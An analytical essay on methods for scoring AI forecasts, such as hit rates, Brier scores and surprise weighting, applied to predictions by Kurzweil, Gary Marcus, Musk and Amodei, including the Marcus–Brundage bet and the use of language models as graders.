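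The next most divisive statement was that electronic devices had "fully replaced" rotating memories and other electromechanical computing devices. Armstrong thought that "fully" might have caused trouble but considered the prediction simply false. He has a good case, since companies were still selling spinning hard disks in 2019. The disagreement probably had more to do with the graders than with the statement, as some of them may have missed the word or not known the facts.

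Kurzweil predicted that by 2019 it would be "fully recognized" that the brain has many specialised regions, each with its own wiring. More than 46% of the volunteers chose "cannot decide" when grading this statement. One reader objected that it was hardly a prediction, because anatomists had recognised specialised regions long before 1999. A volunteer might have chosen "cannot decide" because they didn't know the neuroscience, didn't know what "fully" required or didn't see anything to grade.

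A grading form should offer separate answers for these cases. A better-informed grader can resolve the first, and a list of possible readings can help with the second, but someone has to decide whether the third belongs on that list.

When one grader is stricter than the others across many claims, the disagreement more likely comes from that grader than from the claims. Suppose Dana's grades average 0.2 lower than everyone else's on the same claims. Adding 0.2 to her grades or subtracting 0.2 from everyone else's would remove the difference, but the first assumes that she is too strict and the second that the others are too lenient. It is better to report both averages and ask Dana what standard she applied.

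Graders can all agree and still be wrong if they all miss the same thing. The 2019 volunteers were unanimous on five statements, marking all of them false, and those verdicts look right. Most of the statements were about virtual reality, including a prediction that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images. A commenter on the 2009 results suggested that the volunteers might not know how widespread some new technologies were, while Kurzweil might think they were more widespread than they are. The commenter proposed showing graders Kurzweil's arguments and counting how many changed their minds. That would separate disagreements about facts from disagreements about wording, since new facts should mostly change minds in disagreements about facts.

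### Kurzweil's own grades

Kurzweil rated his record far higher than the volunteers did. In early 2010 he said that 89 of his 108 predictions for 2009 were entirely correct and 13 more were essentially correct, meaning they would come true within a few years. He considered only one simply wrong, and said it was tongue in cheek. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, he later reviewed 147 predictions for the same year and counted 115 as entirely correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. The share he considered entirely or essentially correct therefore fell from 94% to 86%.

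Being generous about dates can't explain much of the gap between 86% and 42%, because Armstrong also allowed two extra years. The number of statements doesn't seem to explain it either. Even if Armstrong's list had contained Kurzweil's 127 successes and 45 failures, the rate would have been 74%.

A more likely cause is that Kurzweil chose easier readings. John Rennie gave several examples in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010). Kurzweil had predicted eyeglasses that project images into people's eyes, and he counted this as correct because some existed, noting that he hadn't said they would be common. But he had predicted that people speaking different languages would "commonly" use translation software on the phone, and he defended that prediction by pointing to apps that appeared at the end of 2009.

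Rennie also showed how a generous reading can make a prediction trivial. In 2005 Kurzweil said that computers would disappear by 2010. If smartphones are enough to make this true, it was already true when he said it, because people in the audience probably had them in their pockets. Graders can test a generous reading by asking whether the claim, read that way, was already true on the day it was stated.

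When the blogger Michael Anissimov listed seven of Kurzweil's predictions that looked wrong, Kurzweil replied that it was unfair to single out seven of 108. His complaint was fair, because you can't judge someone's overall accuracy from a list of their worst predictions. Armstrong's volunteers avoided this problem by grading all the predictions.

Other futurists also give themselves high scores. One reported in *more on technological forecasting accuracy* that 66% of his forecasts were correct and another 22% essentially correct, a total of 88%. That could reflect generous grading, skill or easy questions. It doesn't confirm Kurzweil's 86%, because nobody independent checked either figure.

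Self-grades can also sound like independent findings when other people repeat them. Luu, in *futurist predictions*, quotes Peter Diamandis, who co-founded Singularity University with Kurzweil. Diamandis praises Kurzweil's "stunning 86% accuracy rate" without saying that it is Kurzweil's own estimate. The State of AI Report also grades its own predictions, but it publishes its reasons, so readers can at least challenge the grades.

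### Splitting a sentence

Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use in 2009, mainly for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be "predominantly conventional". Armstrong counted this as two statements. Intelligent roads did not arrive, so a grader could mark the first statement false and the second true, giving Kurzweil half marks even though nothing had changed.

The volunteers and readers disagreed about whether that was fair. One side argued that "A, though B" asserts both A and B, and that each can be right or wrong without the other, unlike "A, because B", where A depends on B. The other side argued that the second half only clarified the first, since anyone who reads that intelligent roads are mainly for long journeys already assumes that local roads are ordinary.

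The first argument is logically right, but the second is stronger for a scorer. The surprise weighting described earlier largely resolves the dispute. If informed people in 1999 thought it 98% likely that local roads would stay conventional, a forecaster who gave that 99% would score only 0.01 bits. The grader can then count two statements without giving Kurzweil much credit for the easy one.

Splitting can also hurt a forecaster. If four statements depend on the same invention and it never appears, a grader counts four failures where the forecaster might count one. Another commenter pointed out that someone could make 1,000 predictions about computer performance in consecutive minutes, and nearly all of them would come true or fail together.

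### Language models as graders

Half of Armstrong's first volunteers never delivered their grades, and people would need weeks to grade thousands of claims. In *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, Goldblatt (2026) used language models instead. The models extracted 2,218 testable claims from 474 posts in Marcus's newsletter, going back to May 2022. Each record includes the claim's date, wording, type (such as descriptive or causal) and target, and a verdict based on the evidence as of 2 March 2026.

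Two automated pipelines graded the claims. Goldblatt described them in a discussion on the programmers' site Hacker News, which frontpage copied. In the first, Claude judged all 2,218 claims using its existing knowledge, without recording its sources. In the second, a more conservative check, ChatGPT compared 164 themes with AI companies' documents. The pipelines agreed on the clearest groups of claims, including those about security flaws and an AI bubble, but disagreed on borderline ones. A final step reconciled their results.

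Goldblatt concluded that Marcus was right more often than wrong where evidence was available, especially when he criticised specific technical faults. The models rated 57% of his 120 claims about hallucinations as supported and 41% of his 63 claims about a bubble as contradicted. According to Goldblatt, the evidence most strongly contradicted Marcus's claims that deep learning was hitting a wall, and he made them more often as the contradictions accumulated. Goldblatt called the overall accuracy figure "a distraction" from this pattern.

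The most common objection was that no person had checked the verdicts. Goldblatt said this was fair, but that the two pipelines agreed on the clearest groups and he had published the data so people could report mistakes. A critic replied that Goldblatt was asking others to do work he should have done first.

Checking a small random sample would answer much of this objection. If someone read 100 random claims and disagreed with ten of the verdicts, the error rate would be about 10%, give or take 6 percentage points. Checking all 100 at five minutes each would take a little over eight hours.

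Claude's verdicts are harder to check than they should be because they come without reasons. One commenter found that Claude had given a verdict of "supported" to a claim that Tesla's product names mislead customers and could cause deaths. Goldblatt cited federal investigations and documented crashes, but conceded that the dataset includes none of this evidence. He accepted that it was "closer to a structured first draft than a final verdict".

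He had no good answer to the objection that a language model was judging claims about language models. A model may assess its own weaknesses poorly, and Marcus criticises the companies that make Claude and ChatGPT. These concerns don't show whether the verdicts are biased for or against Marcus, since a model trained on years of articles about hallucinations might rate his claims too favourably.

Scoring each claim alone can also reward an argument whose conclusion is false. Critics on Hacker News said Marcus combines obvious points, such as that language models make mistakes, with much bolder conclusions, such as that the industry will collapse. If three safe points are true but the bold conclusion they support is false, he scores 75%. One commenter suggested linking the claims in each argument, so that true premises would earn less when the conclusion they support is false. Grading mechanism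 and outcome separately, as in the previous section, has a similar effect without marking down true statements.

Some supported claims hardly seem to be predictions. A commenter found that they included "A cat holding a remote control shouldn't have a human hand" and a definition of sentience. If Marcus gave no date for a crash in his bubble claims, the absence of one by March 2026 can't contradict him, even if two models firmly agree that it hasn't happened.

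Repetition makes the percentages look more precise than they are. If the 164 themes cover the whole dataset, there are about 14 claims per theme, and many could be versions of the same opinion. With 120 independent claims, the 57% for hallucinations would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points from sampling alone. If those 120 claims are repeats of only 12 separate ones, the margin is about 28 points. Merging repeated claims, like the near-copies discussed earlier, would avoid this problem.

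### How reliable are the models?

Studies of fact-checking give some idea of how reliable such verdicts are. Lenz Research asked five leading models to rate the same 1,000 claims, which people had submitted to a fact-checking platform, using five verdicts from true to false. Feedbagel's *Study Finds Frontier AI Models Disagree on Two-Thirds of Basic Fact-Check Claims* reports that at least one model disagreed with the majority on 672 claims, and that the disagreement was significant in 34% of cases.

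The first figure makes the disagreement look worse than it is. If each of five models independently gave an unusual answer to a fifth of the claims, at least one model would do so on 67% of the claims. Some disagreements may also have been only between "true" and "mostly true". Even so, a pundit's score could change noticeably depending on which model the grader used, so relying on a single model is risky.

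Models can also make errors that comparing their answers won't reveal. Mesut Cicek and colleagues gave ChatGPT more than 700 hypotheses from scientific papers and asked ten times whether research had supported each one. Washington State University's *AI gets a D* reports that ChatGPT was right 76.5% of the time in 2024 and 80% in 2025. With two possible answers, guessing would be right 50% of the time, so 80% is 60% of the way from chance to a perfect score. Newer models may do better, but a grader needs to test them on claims with known answers before relying on them for disputed claims.

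Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* advises caution when using chatbots to check claims, particularly about politics, and argues that progress depends on finding good evidence and giving it to the chatbots. For AI predictions, a grader could supply the prediction's possible readings, the thresholds and the sources, and ask the model only whether the evidence meets each threshold. If a model is also asked to decide what a word like "reliable" meant, its answer deserves the same scrutiny as a person's.

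### Setting up a panel

A grading panel should include several symbolic critics and several scaling boosters, ideally with some people from neither camp. Panelists should first grade separately, giving a short reason and a source for each verdict. They can then read one another's reasons and revise their grades. Publishing both rounds would show which disagreements came from missing facts and which remained after everyone had seen the same evidence. Forecasters can explain what they meant, but their grades should not be included in the average.

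Language models can serve as extra graders if the panel publishes their instructions, sources and verdicts. The panel should use models from more than one company and have people check a random sample of the verdicts. Ten runs of the same model shouldn't count as ten graders, because they can all repeat the same mistake.

The panel should average the grades within each camp before comparing camps. Suppose two critics give a claim 0.8 and 0.9, and six boosters each give it 0.3. The average of all eight grades is 0.44, mainly because boosters outnumber critics. Weighting the two camps equally gives 0.58, but no grader chose a grade near that. The published result should start with the range between the camp averages, 0.3 to 0.85, and explain which readings or facts divide the camps.

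## How do the symbolic critics score?

Gary Marcus's 25 predictions for 2025 are a good test of a symbolic critic, because they share a deadline and he sorted them by confidence in advance. He rated 17 as high confidence, six as medium and two as low. At the end of the year, he counted 16 of the 17 high-confidence predictions as correct. He didn't say which one had failed, and he gave no count for the other eight.

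By his own grades, his hit rate for the whole list could therefore be anywhere from 16 out of 25 (64%) to 24 out of 25 (96%). His remarks suggest that some of the eight did less well. He had predicted with medium confidence that neurosymbolic AI would become "much more prominent", but a year later he wrote only that it was starting to rise. He had also thought that the valuations of major AI companies could well start to fall in 2025, but his forecasts for 2026 still allow for them to rise first. The count of 17 is also debatable, because the last high-confidence entry covers three predictions that he made an hour before OpenAI announced o3. Counting them separately would give 19.

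### Nine claims about capability

The list mixes claims about technology with claims about lawsuits, profits, regulation, electricity and jobs. A simple rule is to keep only the predictions about what AI systems would be able to do, and to drop the entry that bundles three older predictions. This leaves nine claims, seven from the high tier and one from each of the others. The selection is easy to repeat, but it probably favours Marcus because it excludes some of his weaker subjects. In his review of earlier forecasts, he admits that he was "flat out wrong about investors", who gave OpenAI far more money than he expected.

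Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* provides an independent check on one of the nine. Taylor collects public forecasts about AI and grades them each year. She judged Marcus correct in claiming that no system would solve more than four of the ten tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher formerly at OpenAI. She thought AI could perhaps answer questions about a new novel, one of the tasks, but couldn't do any four. Taylor also judged Musk's forecast of an AI smarter than any single human mostly false, which supports Marcus's claim that AGI wouldn't arrive in 2025. She didn't grade Marcus's other claims, so their grades are more open to dispute.

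Three more claims earn 1. Language models continued to hallucinate. Nobody released a humanoid robot remotely as capable as Rosie, the robot housekeeper in the cartoon *The Jetsons*, and Marcus points to damning reviews of one early home robot. OpenAI's video generator Sora still had trouble with physics, and when OpenAI released Sora 2 in September 2025, it acknowledged that the model made plenty of mistakes.

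Marcus's prediction that a lack of reliability would "haunt" generative AI gets 0.85, the score already given to a nearly identical claim. Two of the four grades behind that score were based on GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released after the deadline. Older models were probably at least as brittle, so 0.85 may be slightly too low.

The claim that "reasoning flubs" would continue is harder to grade. Apple's puzzle experiments in 2025 showed that reasoning models still failed in ways that a person with a pencil would not. But Marcus's published examples of flubs were mostly short questions about everyday life, and models had largely stopped failing those. Taylor made a similar forecast in 2023. She thought that by 2025 a model might solve a particular puzzle about repeated words but would probably fail a related problem that people find easy. She marked herself wrong because reasoning models had improved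 more than she expected. If "still makes plain errors on some problems" has a weight of 0.75 and "still often fails short everyday questions" has a weight of 0.25, Marcus scores 0.75, because only the first held.

His prediction about AI agents scores 0.8. The best models failed about a third of customer-service tasks, which fits his description of agents as far from reliable. He loses some credit because he allowed exceptions only for "very narrow use cases", and agents were already useful in programming, which isn't narrow.

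The low-confidence claim was that there might be no "GPT-5 level" model in 2025. OpenAI released a model called GPT-5 in August, but Marcus had defined the term as a huge leap in every area, as judged by community consensus, and he called the release underwhelming. The claim was true if it meant that no single release would be recognised by everyone as a leap. It was probably false if it meant that the best models of December 2025 would not be far ahead of GPT-4, because reasoning models and agents could do long tasks that GPT-4 could not. Weighting these readings 0.6 and 0.4 gives a score of 0.6, with a range from 0.27 to 0.86.

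### Three scores for the same claims

The nine grades add up to 8.0, so the hit rate with partial credit is 89%. If only full marks count, the hit rate is five out of nine, or 56%.

A Brier score needs a probability for each tier, and Marcus didn't give any. Reasonable choices are 0.9 for high confidence, 0.7 for medium and 0.4 for low. The low tier is below a half because he wrote only that there "could" be no such model, and people take "possible" to mean roughly 40% on average. If his own count of 16 correct out of 17 in the high tier is right, the Brier score for that tier is (16 × 0.01 + 0.81)/17 = 0.057, which is very good. Using 0.99 for high confidence raises it only to 0.058.

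Surprise weighting also needs baselines, and one comes directly from a market. In August 2025, on a related question on the page for *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications*, the market probability that an AI would solve more than four of the Marcus–Brundage tasks that year was 28%. This makes the baseline for Marcus's claim 0.72, though a price from January would have been better.

Another market gives a rough baseline for the claim about reasoning errors. In April 2025, traders on *Will there be any simple text-based task that most humans can solve* gave a 66% chance that the top models would still fail such tasks at the end of 2026. People had to be able to learn the tasks in under 15 minutes and solve them with pen and paper. Marcus's claim was broader and had an earlier deadline, so its baseline should be higher, perhaps 0.8.

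The remaining baselines are estimates. Informed people were probably more than 90% sure of the safest claims, but the table caps those baselines at 0.9. Otherwise Marcus would lose credit only because his top tier doesn't distinguish "very likely" from "practically certain".

| Claim | Tier | Grade | Brier | Baseline | Surprise (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most four Marcus–Brundage tasks | High | 1 | 0.01 | 0.72 | +0.32 |
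| No AGI | High | 1 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Hallucinations continue | High | 1 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0 |
| No robot like Rosie | High | 1 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Unreliability continues | High | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Agents far from reliable | High | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.80 | −0.06 |
| No GPT-5-level model | Low | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.50 | −0.09 |
| Reasoning flubs continue | High | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.80 | −0.12 |
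| Sora's trouble with physics | Medium | 1 | 0.09 | 0.80 | −0.19 |
| All nine | | 0.89 (average) | 0.10 (average) | | −0.15 (total) |

The Brier and surprise columns score partly true claims reading by reading.

The ranking changes because each score measures something different. The Sora claim ties for first on the hit rate, which ignores confidence. It falls to fifth on the Brier score because Marcus was only moderately sure, and to last on surprise because other people were probably surer than he was. The claim about GPT-5-level models comes last on the hit rate and the Brier score, but not on surprise. Its baseline is the least certain. If informed people gave the claim a 30% chance, it earns +0.16 bits and moves to second on surprise.

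Marcus's total of −0.15 bits is close to zero. Someone who had given the baseline for every claim would have a Brier score of 0.098, compared with his 0.102, and the baselines are too rough for that difference to matter. He was mostly right, but well-informed people would have been right about most of the same things. Even full marks on all nine claims would raise his total only to +0.15 bits.

Four of the nine claims also overlap. Unreliability, hallucinations, reasoning flubs and unreliable agents all mean that AI would continue to make mistakes. Merging them into one claim with their average grade of 0.85 leaves six claims and a hit rate of 91%. The rate hardly changes, but there is less evidence behind it than nine separate claims would provide.

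### Questions that later models answered

People who think Marcus has a poor record usually point to his older lists of questions that language models got wrong. One of these lists is in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, which he published in The Gradient in January 2020. He gave GPT-2 the beginning of a sentence and let it write the rest. When the prompt described putting two trophies on a table and adding another, GPT-2 gave the total as five. For four plates with one cookie each, it gave a total of 24 cookies. It scored about 20.6% on a small benchmark he had recently introduced. Marcus praised its fluency and ability to stick to a topic, but concluded that it had no idea what it was talking about and that researchers should consider different approaches.

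He and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, did the same for the next model that August in *GPT-3, Bloviator*. GPT-3 continued with "You are now dead" after one of their stories described someone adding a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinking it.

In Alexander's 2022 retest, an improved GPT-3 could answer most of the questions he took from the two articles. The following year, *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reported that GPT-4 got all 15 right. The questions had been public for years, so the model might have seen them in training. One commenter tried a couple of reworded versions and found that GPT-4 did just as well, which is mild evidence against memorisation. When GPT-4 came out, Marcus objected in *GPT-4’s successes, and GPT-4’s failures* that nobody outside OpenAI knew what was in the training data, so nobody could explain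 why the model succeeded or predict where it would fail.

A forecast that later models would fail the same 15 questions would have scored 0. Marcus says that was never his argument. In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, his reply to Alexander, he agreed that the chance of a right answer to any given question had gone up. But he said what mattered was whether the general phenomena persisted, not how models handled the specific strings of words he and Davis had tested. He listed the kinds of failure they had in mind, including failures in physical, social and biological reasoning and in tracking objects.

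Marcus also made this point in a forecast before GPT-4 appeared, though it can sound like an excuse. His *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-4*, from December 2022, made seven predictions. The second was that GPT-4 would solve many individual items from earlier benchmarks but "still get tripped up", particularly in longer and more complex scenarios. Both parts of that prediction came true.

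They earn Marcus little credit for being surprising, though. He had offered to bet Alexander that he and Davis would find lots of reasoning failures within a day of getting access to GPT-4. Alexander turned the bet down in his Astral Codex Ten essay because he agreed that they would.

They disagreed about what would happen later. Alexander gave a 66% chance that, before 2030, a language model based on deep learning would make few or no embarrassing errors on practical reasoning problems. He suggested that the standard could be beating a ten-year-old. He had already put the same questions to a five-year-old, who scored 73% against GPT-3's 63%. Traders are also divided. *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications* lists a 50% chance that pure language models will still make "stupid errors" in 2029 and a 67% chance that they will still hallucinate. Marcus could earn real credit for being right about those,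 provided that he and his critics first agree on what counts as a "pure" language model.

The other predictions about GPT-4 were that it would be hard to control, would often hallucinate, would not connect reliably to other software, would not be AGI and would not be aligned with human values. The seventh was that AGI would need more structured systems, with scaling as only part of the solution. In his review, Marcus says the predictions largely held for every model released in 2024, with the seventh still pending. The prediction about connecting to other software has held up worst. It described GPT-4 reasonably well, but programming agents now spend much of their time running other programs.

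Marcus later reissued the list for GPT-5. He explains in *What to expect when you're expecting* that he took nearly every word from the earlier essay and replaced "GPT-4" with "GPT-5". The forecasts count as new because they concern a new model, but anyone who had watched GPT-4 make the mistakes on the list would have found the forecasts less surprising the second time.

A fairer test of the general claim would use the same method with new questions for each new model. Davis could write 100 questions each time under the same rules and time limit, try them on ordinary people, and record the share that the model gets wrong. He should also record the length of the questions, because Marcus conceded in 2022 that getting GPT-4 to fail might take three paragraphs instead of one. A level failure rate would support Marcus's claim that nothing fundamental had changed, while a steady fall towards the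 human rate would count against it.

### Davis and Pinker

In *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (2022), Davis and Marcus reran their whole set of questions from 2020, not just the failures.

| Year | Tests | Success | Failure | Flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 157 | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| 2022 | 80 | 50% | 40% | 10% |

The newer model gave fewer bizarre answers, but its success rate rose by only five percentage points, well within the margin of error. It also got some questions wrong that the old model had got right. In 2020 GPT-3 correctly answered that if two of six frogs leave a log and three join, seven remain, but in 2022 it answered five.

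Davis and Marcus point out that Alexander retested only questions that GPT-3 had failed, so he could find improvement but never deterioration. If a model has an even chance of answering each question correctly on each try, and someone asks it six questions it failed before, it will get three right on average without having improved. It will get four or more right about a third of the time. Alexander found four clear successes out of six. Luck can't explain GPT-4's score of 15 out of 15, which would have a chance of about 1 in 33,000 with the same even odds.

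They designed their questions to be hard and dropped any that a GPT-3-based game had handled well in an earlier trial, so the set wasn't a fair sample of everyday questions either. They also graded strictly. Asked about eating soup without a spoon, GPT-3 sensibly suggested that the diner ask the waiter for one, but it failed the question because it added that a fork might do. These choices make the success rates look low, but they affect the comparison between years less, as long as the grading stayed the same.

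Davis did well in this episode. He criticised a biased test, ran a better one and published results that included real improvements. His warning that models don't improve on every question was correct in 2022, though it gave little indication of how fast they would improve on average.

The psychologist Steven Pinker made a riskier prediction. In *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*, he considered Alexander's suggestion that each larger GPT would avoid the blunders Marcus and Davis had found in the one before. "Perhaps, though I doubt it," he wrote. If that means a 30% chance, his Brier score for GPT-4's performance on the 15 questions is (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49, worse than the 0.25 he would have scored by saying 50%. Pinker could object that Alexander's suggestion covered every future model, so one success doesn't settle whether it was right.

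Later models have also cast doubt on Pinker's explanation. He wrote that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or write legal briefs because the program had no way to represent intentions. People now use its successors for both, so either those models have acquired something that functions like a representation of intentions, or the tasks didn't require one.

Davis and Pinker don't provide fully independent evidence about symbolic critics. Davis wrote a book with Marcus, Pinker supervised Marcus's doctorate, and Pinker's doubts relied partly on arguments from Marcus and Davis. Their scores still differ, because the critics who predicted that some errors would remain have done well, while Pinker did badly when he doubted that particular errors would go away.

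### The bet with Brundage

Marcus has also tried to settle criteria in advance. In June 2022, Wadhwa and Marcus challenged Musk over his optimism about AGI in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*. Marcus later found a willing opponent in Brundage, and the two agreed on ten tasks in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* on 30 December 2024.

| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
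| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and know when to laugh; answer questions about a new novel; write accurate short biographies and obituaries; learn almost any new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description |
| The most capable people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; convert mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

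If AI can do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. They left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the result wouldn't depend on robotics.

At those odds, Brundage would need to be about 91% sure of winning to break even. Both men say the odds reflect his confidence and shouldn't be used to infer Marcus's beliefs. They have also promised to donate their full amounts whoever wins, so 91% is only a rough guide to Brundage's confidence. But in January 2025, the 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* collectively gave Marcus an 83% chance. Scored at 91% relative to that forecast, Brundage would gain 2.4 bits by winning and lose 3.2 by losing. If Marcus is 90% sure of himself,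 he would gain only 0.12 bits by winning.

The threshold helps explain those odds. A system that fails three tasks loses the bet, so AI has to manage at least one of the Pulitzer, Oscar and Nobel tasks. One reader said these tasks verged on superintelligence and told Marcus he had probably got a good deal. The same forecasters expected AI to manage the easier tasks soon, and gave a 99% chance that it would be able to read a novel and reliably answer questions about it before 2030.

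The terms address several problems that make ordinary predictions hard to grade. They rule out using ten completely separate systems but allow some tailoring for each task. They also suggest a limit of about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task. A panel accepted by both men will decide, and it can consult anyone and take months if necessary.

The bet still wouldn't pass the clarity test, because "Pulitzer-caliber" has no sharp threshold and the judges can count a task as feasible even if nobody has tried it. They may therefore have to decide what a system could have done, which they couldn't look up in a newspaper.

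The mathematics task shows how hard it can be to write one clear criterion. It originally covered "arbitrary" proofs. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns, Davis, who had devised the task, suggested testing a system on 20 papers from different areas. The papers could rely only on results that were already in libraries of computer-checkable mathematics, or that the system could reach by reading a limited number of extra pages, with the limit still to be announced. A system would have to convert all 20, so one with a 95% chance of success on each paper would have only a 36% chance of passing.

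### What the systems of late 2026 add

The bet is still open in October 2026, with almost 15 months to go. *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, July 2026) reported that AI had solved another century-old problem. The proof-conversion task therefore looks more achievable, but finding one proof is different from converting 20 papers without a failure. Judges would also have to decide whether solving an old problem is "paradigm-shifting", as the discovery task requires.

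AI shows less sign of success in long creative work. *Hurtling through 2026* set a standard for AI-made games, such as a text adventure with at least ten hours of play as good as an acclaimed example of the genre. Two current models both rated the standard as clearly unmet. Their ratings are weak evidence about books and screenplays, but they suggest why the last few tasks may be the hardest.

The newer systems don't change the grades for 2025, but some of the same claims would be riskier today. METR's time horizon for Claude Mythos Preview makes "far from reliable" harder to defend for agents doing software work. It would also be harder to argue that no model is a huge leap beyond GPT-4. The claim about hallucinations has held up better, since GPT-5.5 still had trouble distinguishing questions it could answer correctly from those it couldn't.

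In his forecasts for 2026, Marcus predicted that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027 and that home robots would be "all demo and very little product". He also predicted that these forecasts would be less accurate than the previous year's, because the field had become more open to new ideas. A grader should leave this last prediction out of Marcus's total, since it comes true when the others fail.

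## How do the scaling boosters score?

Marcus earned full marks for predicting that AGI wouldn't arrive in 2025, and he named Elon Musk as the person he was contradicting. Musk could still get partial credit. In April 2024 he guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025, and some readings of "smarter" are easier to satisfy than AGI.

Musk defined AGI as AI smarter than the smartest human. That definition is the best guide to what he meant, so demanding readings get most of the weight. Recall of facts gets no weight, because machines were already better at it than people when he spoke.

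| Reading | Threshold | Weight | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best at everything | Beats the best person at nearly every kind of mental work | 0.50 | 0 |
| Best all-rounder | More capable overall than any one person, despite some weak spots | 0.35 | 0 |
| Best exam candidate | Beats any one person's total on hard questions from many fields | 0.15 | 1 |

The best models of late 2025 failed too often at long jobs to satisfy either of the demanding readings. METR's 80% time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 was 27 minutes, and a competent employee can reliably do much longer tasks. Musk's prediction does better on the exam reading. According to *2025 in AI predictions*, Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic subjects. Probably nobody could match that unaided, because nobody is a specialist in so many fields.

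Musk therefore scores 0.15, with a range from 0.04 to 0.41. A strict grader could lower this to 0 by arguing that models already beat any one person on some broad exams in early 2024. Taylor judged the claim "mostly false" and added that the uneven abilities of current systems make it hard to evaluate.

Musk also said "within two years", which would extend the deadline to April 2026, but the later deadline doesn't improve his score. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude still performed much worse than skilled people at choosing which goals to pursue.

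In 2025 Musk made a new forecast of a "digital superintelligence" that would be "smarter than any human at anything". He said it might arrive that year and, if not, "next year for sure". This forecast is easier to grade because it has a definition and a firm deadline at the end of 2026. It also risks a worse score. If "for sure" is read as 0.95, a failed forecast gets a Brier score of 0.90, compared with 0.49 for a failed "probably" at 0.7.

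### Which code did Amodei mean?

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made his best-known forecast on 10 March 2025. In the transcript of the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he described a world where "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and said "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it. He said programmers would still have to decide what an app should do and whether its design was secure.

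At the same event, Amodei gave 70% or 80% confidence to a different forecast, that AI would match Nobel Prize winners in many fields within about two to four years. A grader shouldn't apply that number to the claim about code.

The press soon made the claim broader and more certain. Fortune (2025) reported that AI would write 90% of "all the code produced", and a photo caption changed Amodei's "may" to "will". Amodei had said only "the code", so the verdict on his prediction depends on which code he meant.

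| "The code" | AI's share in autumn 2025 | Weight | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| All software | About 40%, or 20–25% of code in actual use | 0.45 | 0 |
| Code merged at Anthropic | About 50% | 0.35 | 0 |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts run once | Probably nearer 90% than 50% | 0.10 | Unscored |
| Code on some Anthropic teams | About 90% | 0.10 | 1 |

(Programmers merge code when they add it to a codebase that their colleagues share.)

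The estimates for all software come from Claude, Anthropic's own chatbot, which The Information asked to grade the prediction. Claude gave it an F, citing industry surveys. A chatbot's summary is weak evidence, but 40% is so far below 90% that a moderate error wouldn't change the grade. The other estimates come from *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025) by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. They are also rough, because he relied on conversations with Anthropic employees and Amodei's public statements.

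Greenblatt applied the prediction to Anthropic alone, which he considered charitable. The wider reading has more weight here because Amodei was answering a question about employment. Still, he introduced the forecast with "what we are finding", which suggests he had his own company's experience in mind.

The reading that the prediction was about some teams comes mostly from what Amodei said later. In October 2025 he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and several companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether Claude was writing 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei said it was on many teams, but "not uniformly". Journalists repeated his first answer, and Greenblatt complained that Amodei never clearly corrected it.

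The testable readings give a score of 0.11, with a range from 0.03 to 0.33. Taylor called the prediction "false in the relevant sense" and said the number of lines isn't a relevant measure.

Greenblatt also estimated how much Amodei should lose for being wrong. He took the statement to imply about a 65% chance of success within six months, and guessed that he would have gained a little over 1 bit on Amodei. That would mean he had privately given the prediction roughly a 25% chance. He hadn't published a probability in advance, so this is based only on his recollection.

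### Eight times as much code

The share of lines written by AI is a poor measure of how much work AI does, because AI can add code without replacing any that engineers write. If engineers write the same 100 lines by hand as before and AI adds 900 lines of tests and one-off scripts, AI has written 90% of the code without reducing how much the engineers type.

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. It also reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If the engineer wrote 20% of that code, that would be 1.6 times their entire daily output in 2024. The true figure could be lower, since Claude wrote "more than" 80% and the typical engineer may differ from the company average. But the figures don't show that people were writing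 less code by hand.

Anthropic warns that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR (2026) suggests several possible reasons, including that AI might use more than twice as many lines as a person for the same function. If it uses exactly twice as many, AI that writes 80% of the lines writes only two-thirds of the functions.

### A strict deadline and a discount

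The May 2026 figure came eight months after Amodei's deadline and confirms only that Claude had passed 80%. Greenblatt had expected 90% to take 9 to 15 months from the original prediction, so the time range he gave had almost ended by then.

Amodei's prediction scores 0 under a strict deadline if it is read as a claim about Anthropic's merged code, but it could still get substantial credit if credit halves with each year of delay. That rate seems lenient for a six-month forecast, so the table also includes scores with credit halving every six months.

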